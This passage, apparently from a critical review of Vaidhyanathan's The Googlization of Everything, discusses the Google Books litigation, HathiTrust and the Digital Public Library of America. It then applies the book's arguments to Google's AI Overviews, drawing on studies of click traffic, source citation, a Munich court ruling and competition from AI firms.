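Vaidhyanathan's best-informed opponent was Paul Courant, an economist who was provost of the University of Michigan when it joined Google Books and later ran its library. In *On being in bed with Google*, Courant (2007) agreed that no single company should control access to the great libraries' collections, but argued that Google did not have such control because Michigan received a copy of every file and could keep it forever. Google was on course to scan Michigan's seven million volumes for free in six years. At 50,000 volumes a year, a generous estimate of the Open Content Alliance's pace, the same job would take 140 years. Courant said he would happily take the money from a charitable foundation instead, and asked whether anyone could name one willing to provide it.

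Vaidhyanathan posted the essay on his blog with a list of questions, and The Googlization of Everything (2007) records the exchange. He asked how users could report bad scans, what made the library's copy legal, what protected readers' confidentiality, and why public librarians were signing non-disclosure agreements. Courant pointed to a clause that let Michigan stop the work if Google's scans kept falling short, and said the libraries would preserve the files even if Google didn't last. He considered the copying lawful under fair use, but his reply that day did not address confidentiality.

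When the settlement arrived, Courant described it as a move from a universal library to a "universal bookstore", which he thought was still pretty good. In his post, reprinted in The Googlization of Everything's *The Google Settlement* (2008), he argues that even if Google had won completely in court, libraries could not have shown readers the full text of books in copyright without negotiating with the owners, sometimes book by book.

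A commenter on Vaidhyanathan's post, who was responsible for a research library and referred to Michigan's as "we", argued that the libraries' agreements with Google were non-exclusive, so the libraries were free to build something better if they could find the energy and money. This is a good defence of the scanning contracts, because anyone else could copy the same books. It is a weaker defence of the settlement, which offered Google a licence that competitors had no practical way to obtain.

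In his 2011 Publishers Weekly interview, Vaidhyanathan answered that the project had cost libraries more than Courant assumed and benefited them less. He also called it a fallacy to assume that nobody else would ever have done the work. If people want a universal digital library, he said, they should write a plan, change the laws and raise the money. Courant replied that the costs to Michigan had been "material but not overwhelming", and that Vaidhyanathan should count the benefits before discounting them. He admitted that nobody can know what would have happened without Google, but said that no one else had been doing the job or was doing it now. He also doubted that Congress would help, since he thought it made copyright law worse every time it intervened.

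Courant had better evidence about the costs, because Vaidhyanathan offered no figures in the interview. Vaidhyanathan's reply about the alternative is harder to dismiss, because a library that has already handed its books to Google has less reason to campaign for a public programme. The absence of such a programme therefore doesn't prove that one was impossible.

### What the courts decided

Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement on March 22, 2011. He found it unfair to the class members who had relied on the named plaintiffs to represent them. According to the magazine Asterisk, he also objected that it would give Google a near monopoly on orphan works. The ruling came just after Vaidhyanathan's book went to press and vindicated his main criticism.

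Vaidhyanathan's predictions about fair use were less accurate. Web search engines copy pages unless the owners opt out, while copyright normally requires anyone copying a book to ask permission first. He wrote in 2007 that Google was imposing the Web's custom on books and that "courts will recoil". A year later he was still confident that Google would lose. In 2011 he added that if Google won in the Supreme Court, Congress would listen to the big content companies and restrict fair use, which could even endanger Web search.

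Chin accepted Google's fair use defence in November 2013, and the Second Circuit upheld his decision in October 2015. The appeals court reasoned that a search index serves a different purpose from the books themselves and that snippets are a poor substitute for reading them. Google's profit motive did not change its conclusion. The court also held that Google could lawfully give the libraries their copies, which settled one of the questions Vaidhyanathan had put to Courant. The Illusion of More reported that the Supreme Court then declined to hear the case.

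The Authors Guild also sued HathiTrust, the shared digital library in which many of Google's partner libraries store their scans. Judge Harold Baer ruled for the libraries in 2012 and wrote that he could not imagine a definition of fair use that would exclude their project. According to The Laboratorium's *Google Books Round 86* (2014), the appeals court reached much the same result in plainer language.

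Vaidhyanathan predicted that Congress would restrict fair use if Google won in the Supreme Court. Google won without a Supreme Court ruling, but its victory was just as final, and Congress did not restrict fair use afterward.

Courant was right that a victory in court wouldn't open most out-of-print books to readers. Asterisk reports that about five million of the first seven million library books Google scanned were in copyright but out of print, and readers still can't open most such books online. In 2015 the Copyright Office recommended a pilot scheme that would license them collectively unless their owners opted out, but Congress didn't act on it. The European Union adopted a similar arrangement in 2019, so legislation can solve the problem, as Vaidhyanathan had insisted. But Americans who waited for Congress instead of accepting the settlement still have no universal library or bookstore.

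American judges have since had to decide how far the precedent protects companies that copy text to train AI. Ross Intelligence had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a research tool. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas applied the Second Circuit's test of how much of the copied text reaches the public. Ross passed because its users never saw the summaries, but it lost the case because its tool competed with Thomson Reuters' own service, and it appealed. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train language models was fair use, as was scanning books it had bought, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. Google had borrowed its books from libraries that owned them, so piracy was not at issue in its case.

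### A 50-year public plan

In the book's conclusion, Vaidhyanathan proposes an alternative, the Human Knowledge Project. Its goal is "to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible" (pp. 204-5), which is Google's mission statement without the last two words. He told *Inside Higher Ed* that the project would be a 50-year, public and global plan to design, legislate for and fund a digital library service. But in a passage that The New Atlantis reprints, he suggested that it could take 10, 20 or even 50 years, and allowed that people might decide after a few conversations that it wasn't worth the cost.

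The project's members would begin with questions about the network, hardware and software, technical protocols, laws, staff and library buildings (pp. 206-7). They would also consider formats for single works, dictionaries and encyclopedias, and works that many people write together. Vaidhyanathan wanted to settle these matters in "a deliberative forum" instead of leaving them to markets and "secretive contracts" (p. 205). Connecting poor children to knowledge would take priority over faster access for people who already have plenty (p. 204).

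Vaidhyanathan modeled the Human Knowledge Project on the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA. In a 2011 talk to librarians, reported in American Libraries' *Vaidhyanathan Speaks on the Limitations of Benevolence* (2011), he said that a private company, evidently Celera Genomics, had offered to build the genome project's database for free in exchange for the right to profit from it. The scientists refused, he said, and built their own just as quickly despite too little money and poor coordination. In his analogy, Google is the company, and libraries could have refused its offer as the scientists did.

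De Rivera thinks the analogy fails. Sequencing the genome was one scientific task, however difficult, whereas digitizing knowledge involves millions of people who keep producing information and affects every business and political interest that depends on that information. He adds that drug companies commercialized the practical uses of the genome anyway. Copyright is another difference, as the Google Books litigation made plain. Most books in a research library have copyright owners, whereas scientists didn't need a copyright owner's permission to read a gene. The comparison does support the more modest claim that a public body can refuse a company's offer and still finish the work. Celera could also use the public project's data, so a public library of this kind would not have to exclude Google.

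Thierer objected to the idea of a plan. Vaidhyanathan had written that it is more important to have sources of knowledge that will work in a hundred years than "a collection of poor images that we can see next week" (p. 204). Thierer replied that nobody can know which sources will work in ten years, let alone a hundred, and that people find out only by experiment. He doubted that a Human Knowledge Project could have designed Wikipedia, and thought it would have spent billions trying to improve on *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He also warned that companies might capture a powerful public agency and use it for their own ends.

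This is a strong argument against choosing file formats and software for the next 50 years, but a weaker one against trying to make a collection last. Librarians don't need to predict which format will survive if they keep several copies and convert the files when technology changes. Wikipedia is also an awkward example for a defender of markets, since volunteers write it and a charity runs it.

### What the libraries built

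HathiTrust is the closest thing to the library Vaidhyanathan wanted. A group of research libraries founded it in 2008, largely to hold the copies that Google had given them. It had 52 member libraries and more than eight million volumes in early 2011, by Courant's count. Cohen (2026), in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books*, puts it at over 200 libraries and 19 million volumes. Librarians control it and do not answer to shareholders, which was one of Vaidhyanathan's main demands. But most of its early contents came from the partnership with Google that he opposed, and no government planned it.

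The Digital Public Library of America was closer to his proposal in spirit. Darnton, one of its leading advocates, said in an interview excerpted by Price (2011), in *Q&A Interview With Harvard University Librarian, Dr. Robert Darnton*, that he would not leave the job to Google because its project had become a commercial enterprise "attached to a gigantic monopoly". The *Harvard Crimson*, in an article quoted in DPLA's *Press* (2011), described a plan to digitize every book in the world and make them available to every American. The library that opened in April 2013, with money from foundations and federal agencies, was much more modest. It is mainly a shared catalogue that links to items on the websites of libraries, archives and museums, and it had to work within the same copyright law as everyone else.

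Libraries are also preparing their scans for AI research. In June 2025 Harvard, with funding from Microsoft and OpenAI, released a dataset of nearly a million public-domain books that Google had scanned from the university's shelves. In August 2026 the Mellon Foundation gave $5 million over five years to HathiTrust, Northeastern University's library and Authors Alliance, a non-profit group for authors who want their work to reach the public. Courant had asked in 2007 for the name of a foundation that would pay for a public alternative. Mellon's grant comes to about 26 cents for each volume in HathiTrust. It will pay for better catalogue records, an interactive search service and lawful access to the text for non-commercial researchers, including those who want to build specialised language models.

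## How the argument fares with AI systems that answer questions

Vaidhyanathan wrote about Google as a company that ranked other people's pages. Since May 2024 Google has also placed answers written by a language model above those pages, and applying the book's argument to them is left to later readers. Vaidhyanathan himself was unimpressed by generative AI early on. In a 2023 Guardian column, *My students are using AI to cheat*, he reported four cases of students using programs like ChatGPT in a course of 120, and remarked that the systems "don't work well at all". That judgement has dated quickly, and the column is about cheating, not search.

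### From a list of links to a written answer

A search engine that writes answers still starts by retrieving pages that match the query. It selects some of them and gives their text to a language model, which composes a reply. The user sees the reply with a few links beside it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains that Google runs a custom version of its Gemini model together with its ordinary ranking system. Ranking therefore still matters, but Google now also decides which pages the reply draws on and how it represents their content.

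Google made these replies, called AI Overviews, part of ordinary search in the United States in May 2024. By late 2025 they appeared in 229 of the 243 countries and territories tested in *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026). In 2025 Google added AI Mode, which works like a chatbot, and the redesign of May 2026 combined it with AI Overviews. According to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, the new search box accepts images, files, videos and browser tabs as well as text, suggests how to word a question, and lets people continue from an AI Overview into a conversation. Google still shows links, although the presenter of On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* said the company was "killing the link".

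AI Overviews appear without users asking for them. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that users can remove one by adding "-AI" to the query or switching to the "Web" tab. Vaidhyanathan thought this sort of choice meant little, since people have to know about it before they can use it.

### Who still gets visitors

Before AI Overviews, a site that ranked well could at least expect visitors. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 15 percent of visits to pages without an AI Overview and 8 percent of visits to pages with one. The difference held when the researchers controlled for the type of query, but they could not show that the Overviews caused it. People clicked a source cited in the Overview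 about 1 percent of the time. The researchers collected the result pages in April, weeks after some of the searches, so a few people may have seen pages that differed from the ones analyzed.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) provide much stronger evidence. Early in 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google and Chrome, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group searched as usual. For the second, a browser extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up so that the page looked normal. The extension sent the third group to AI Mode.

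Google produced an Overview for about 42 percent of queries. On those queries, people who saw the Overview made 0.38 clicks on unpaid results per search, 38 percent fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose extension hid it. Their searches were also 33 percent more likely to end without any click. The two groups behaved alike on queries that produced no Overview, as one would expect if the Overviews caused the difference. Other websites lost visitors from unpaid results, but clicks on Google's advertisements did not change.

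The second group also rated the quality of results and the ease of finding things about as highly as the first. This is some evidence against Thierer's view that people use Google's products because the products give them what they want. Overviews could still be useful, since a survey after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search. The study also used paid participants who were fairly active desktop users.

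The measured effect on a single large website is smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French counterparts. Google had introduced Overviews in the United States in 2024 but not yet in Germany or France, so the other editions indicate how traffic might have changed without them. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and 4.82 percent relative to the French, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and many queries there produced no Overview, so the effect on people who saw one was probably larger. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* gives a figure of about 15 percent for Wikipedia, but the October 2026 version of the study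 supports only the lower figure of about 5 percent.

Google disputes the general picture. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the company's head of search, wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" year to year, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where people don't quickly click back. She blamed contrary reports on flawed methods but published no figures. In an interview summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone gets a quick fact and leaves.

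If that were so, the visits that remain should last longer. In a later account of their experiment, which revises the reduction in clicks to 39.8 percent, Agarwal and Sen report no difference between the groups in how often people bounced or how long they stayed. Reid's claim about the total is harder to check. It could be true even if each search yields fewer clicks, provided people now search more, as Google says they do. The experiment found no such increase, but habits may take longer than two weeks to change. Even if the total is stable, large amounts of traffic can shift between sites, and Reid herself says that forums and videos are gaining while others lose. Southern (2026), in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*, reports one large publisher's loss, though a single company's traffic can fall for many reasons.

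The evidence came too late for the American antitrust case. In his September 2025 opinion, Judge Mehta refused to give publishers a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products, because no publisher had testified. "There can be no cure without evidence to support it," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Radsch's *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026). Radsch argues that Agarwal and Sen have now supplied the evidence, and that competition authorities in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and India can still use it.

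Vaidhyanathan was right that one company's page design can decide who gets an audience, but he was concerned about pages that Google ranked too low for anyone to find. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the first three results lost the most clicks, so a page now loses visitors even after reaching the top.

### Which sources the answers use

Grossman and colleagues, at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, tested whether AI answers rely on the same sources as ordinary results. They sent Google 14,212 queries in December 2025, including real searches, shopping questions, debate topics and the names of politicians. They compared the ordinary results, the AI Overview and the reply from Gemini, Google's chatbot, for a main set of 11,500 queries. They scored overlap as the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of different sources across both. Ordinary results and Overviews averaged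 0.18, which means most of their sources differed. For comparison, two lists of nine sources with three in common would score 0.20.

Overviews cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than Google's ordinary results did. This fits Vaidhyanathan's claim that Google has its own stake in what it shows, although the study measured the citations and not the reasons for them. The low overlap between Overviews and ordinary results is weaker evidence, because low overlap isn't bias in itself and Google's ordinary results overlap even less with Bing's.

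Websites that block Google-Extended, the control that keeps their pages out of Gemini, appeared less often in Overviews. Google says that blocking it has no effect on Overviews or on ranking. Grossman told NJIT that the reasons were unclear and that Google was unwilling to discuss such questions. Publishers who opt out may be losing visibility in Overviews without being able to check, which is close to Vaidhyanathan's original complaint about the "black box".

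The two largest studies reached opposite results on whether AI answers favour famous sites. In the New Jersey data, the first source came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7 percent of queries in ordinary search, but 40.0 percent in AI Overviews. Aral and colleagues, who collected 2.8 million results from around the world, found that AI answers linked more to the top 1,000 sites and less to obscure ones than ordinary search did. The two studies used different queries and different lists of popular sites. Some of Aral and colleagues' supplementary figures also seem to conflict with their conclusion. Of the domains that Overviews cited, 23.3 percent were too obscure to appear on the list of the top million, against 21.2 percent for ordinary results. Both findings can be true, because these figures are overall totals and the main comparison goes query by query, but I would not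 base policy on either study's result yet.

Aral and colleagues also measured how varied the information was. They converted each sentence of an AI answer, and each snippet on an ordinary results page, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the distance between every pair within the same answer or page. By this measure, AI answers were less varied on every topic. Part of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of text, since sentences in one continuous text are likely to resemble each other more than snippets by ten different writers.

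Grossman and colleagues found that AI answers cite more low-credibility sources, and more right-leaning and centrist ones, than ordinary search does. But the ratings they used covered only about a fifth of the domains. For searches about politicians, 11.4 percent of the rated sources in Overviews had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6 percent in ordinary results, a small difference.

Google's handling of Covid queries is the clearest example of unannounced rule-making. Google answered 1 percent of the Covid queries with AI in 2024 and 66 percent in 2025. Aral and colleagues link the change to President Trump's order of January 2025 against government pressure on platforms, and say it happened "almost overnight". They can't establish that from their data, because they measured almost a year apart and used only 74 Covid queries. Whatever the reason, Google changed how it handled a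 sensitive medical subject in many countries at once, and outsiders learned of it by running the same searches twice.

AI answers may also divide the public more than personalization did, and in a way Vaidhyanathan did not discuss. When Grossman and colleagues ran a query twice at the same moment, from the same place and type of device, the sources in the two Overviews had an overlap of 0.66, against 0.78 for ordinary results. Changing "what is" to "what's", or adding a question mark, reduced the agreement further. Two neighbours with the same question can therefore get different sources, and somewhat different text, even if Google knows nothing about either of them.

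### Google's own words

Vaidhyanathan's point that Google is not neutral is easier to see in an AI answer. A third of the AI Overviews that Google produced for debate questions, such as whether to reform immigration laws, opened with a yes or a no. Another Overview named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua before it took place. The only cited source that supported this was a satirical sports account, and Joshua went on to win the match.

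Links can make such errors more convincing. Aral and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people trusted AI answers more when references were added, even if the references were wrong or invented. The effect was larger among people with less education and those who worked outside technology, much the same people Vaidhyanathan worried about in 2009.

A German court has held Google to a stricter standard for writing answers than for ranking results. On May 28, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I granted a preliminary injunction over AI Overviews that falsely connected publishers with subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law normally treats a search engine as an indirect participant in any harm its results do, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held Google directly liable instead,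 because the Overviews made assertions that appeared nowhere in the cited pages.

The court's reasoning is close to Vaidhyanathan's account of how Google came to power. German judges had excused search engines from checking everything they list because the internet would be unusable without search engines. Vaidhyanathan similarly concedes that somebody had to bring order to the Web. The Munich judges held that nobody needs an Overview for that purpose, since the links already serve it. They also rejected the defence that users can check the sources themselves, which Google repeated in a statement reported by The Decoder (2026).

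The ruling gives his wider argument less support than it may seem to, because it keeps the protection for ordinary results and so preserves the distinction between neutral ranking and authorship that he questioned. It is also provisional. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. Other German courts have reached similar conclusions under different laws, and one of those cases may go to the Federal Court of Justice.

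### Telling people what to do next

The book quotes Schmidt's 2010 remark that people want Google to tell them what to do next (p. 200). Google's plans of May 2026 come close to this. The company announced "information agents" that run in the background and report back, for example when a flat that meets the user's requirements comes on the market. It also promised to find places for an evening out and, for some services, to phone businesses on the user's behalf. For bookings, Google supplies a link and the user completes the purchase. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two personal agents of 2026, go further because they act through their users' accounts.

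A person reading a list of ten flats can scroll down or try another website, but someone who relies on an agent may never learn which flats it left out. The agent also needs a good deal of information about its user. Unlike people in Vaidhyanathan's cryptopticon, these users hand over information knowingly, to get something done.

Vaidhyanathan's criticism of defaults fits AI Overviews, which appear unless people avoid them, better than it fits personalization in AI Mode. Google says that AI Mode uses Gmail and Google Photos only if the user connects them. If many people do, the studies that found little personalization in ordinary search will be a poor guide to what those people see.

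It is also unclear whether Schmidt was right about what people want. In Agarwal and Sen's study, many participants who were sent to AI Mode for every search dropped out, and others installed software to get around it. But Google reports that AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users. People may well like such a tool for some questions but resent having to use it for all of them.

Vaidhyanathan noticed the ambition early, but he did not foresee agents that spend money or send messages. Two of the best-known examples come from Google's competitors, which supports Ritzer's complaint about the book's focus on one company.

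### New rivals

The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic refutes the strongest version of Vaidhyanathan's claim that only Microsoft could match Google's server farms. Neither firm existed in 2011, and according to TIME (2026), Google had to catch up with both. Petersen had objected that small firms could rent computing power, and the two companies largely did, OpenAI from Microsoft and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. But they needed enormous sums and depended on a few owners of data centres, including Google. Google's parent company expects to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure and chips. Physical infrastructure is still a barrier, though a newcomer can overcome it with money and a partnership.

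Google's apparent dominance depends on which services are counted. Aral and colleagues cite an estimate that in August 2025 Google had 92 percent of AI search traffic, with ChatGPT and six other chatbots sharing the rest. Among generative AI services alone, TIME puts Gemini's share at a little over a quarter, up from 7 percent a year earlier. MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, thought Google's future "far from certain". Its business has held up so far, with search revenue rising 19 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning*.

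Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also weaken the barrier. A small firm can build an answering service on one without paying to train it. The firm still needs computers to run the model and an up-to-date index of the Web to supply it with pages, and Google has spent more than 25 years building its index. Mehta's order that Google share some of that index with qualified competitors could help such a firm more than a cheaper model would, if the order survives the appeal.
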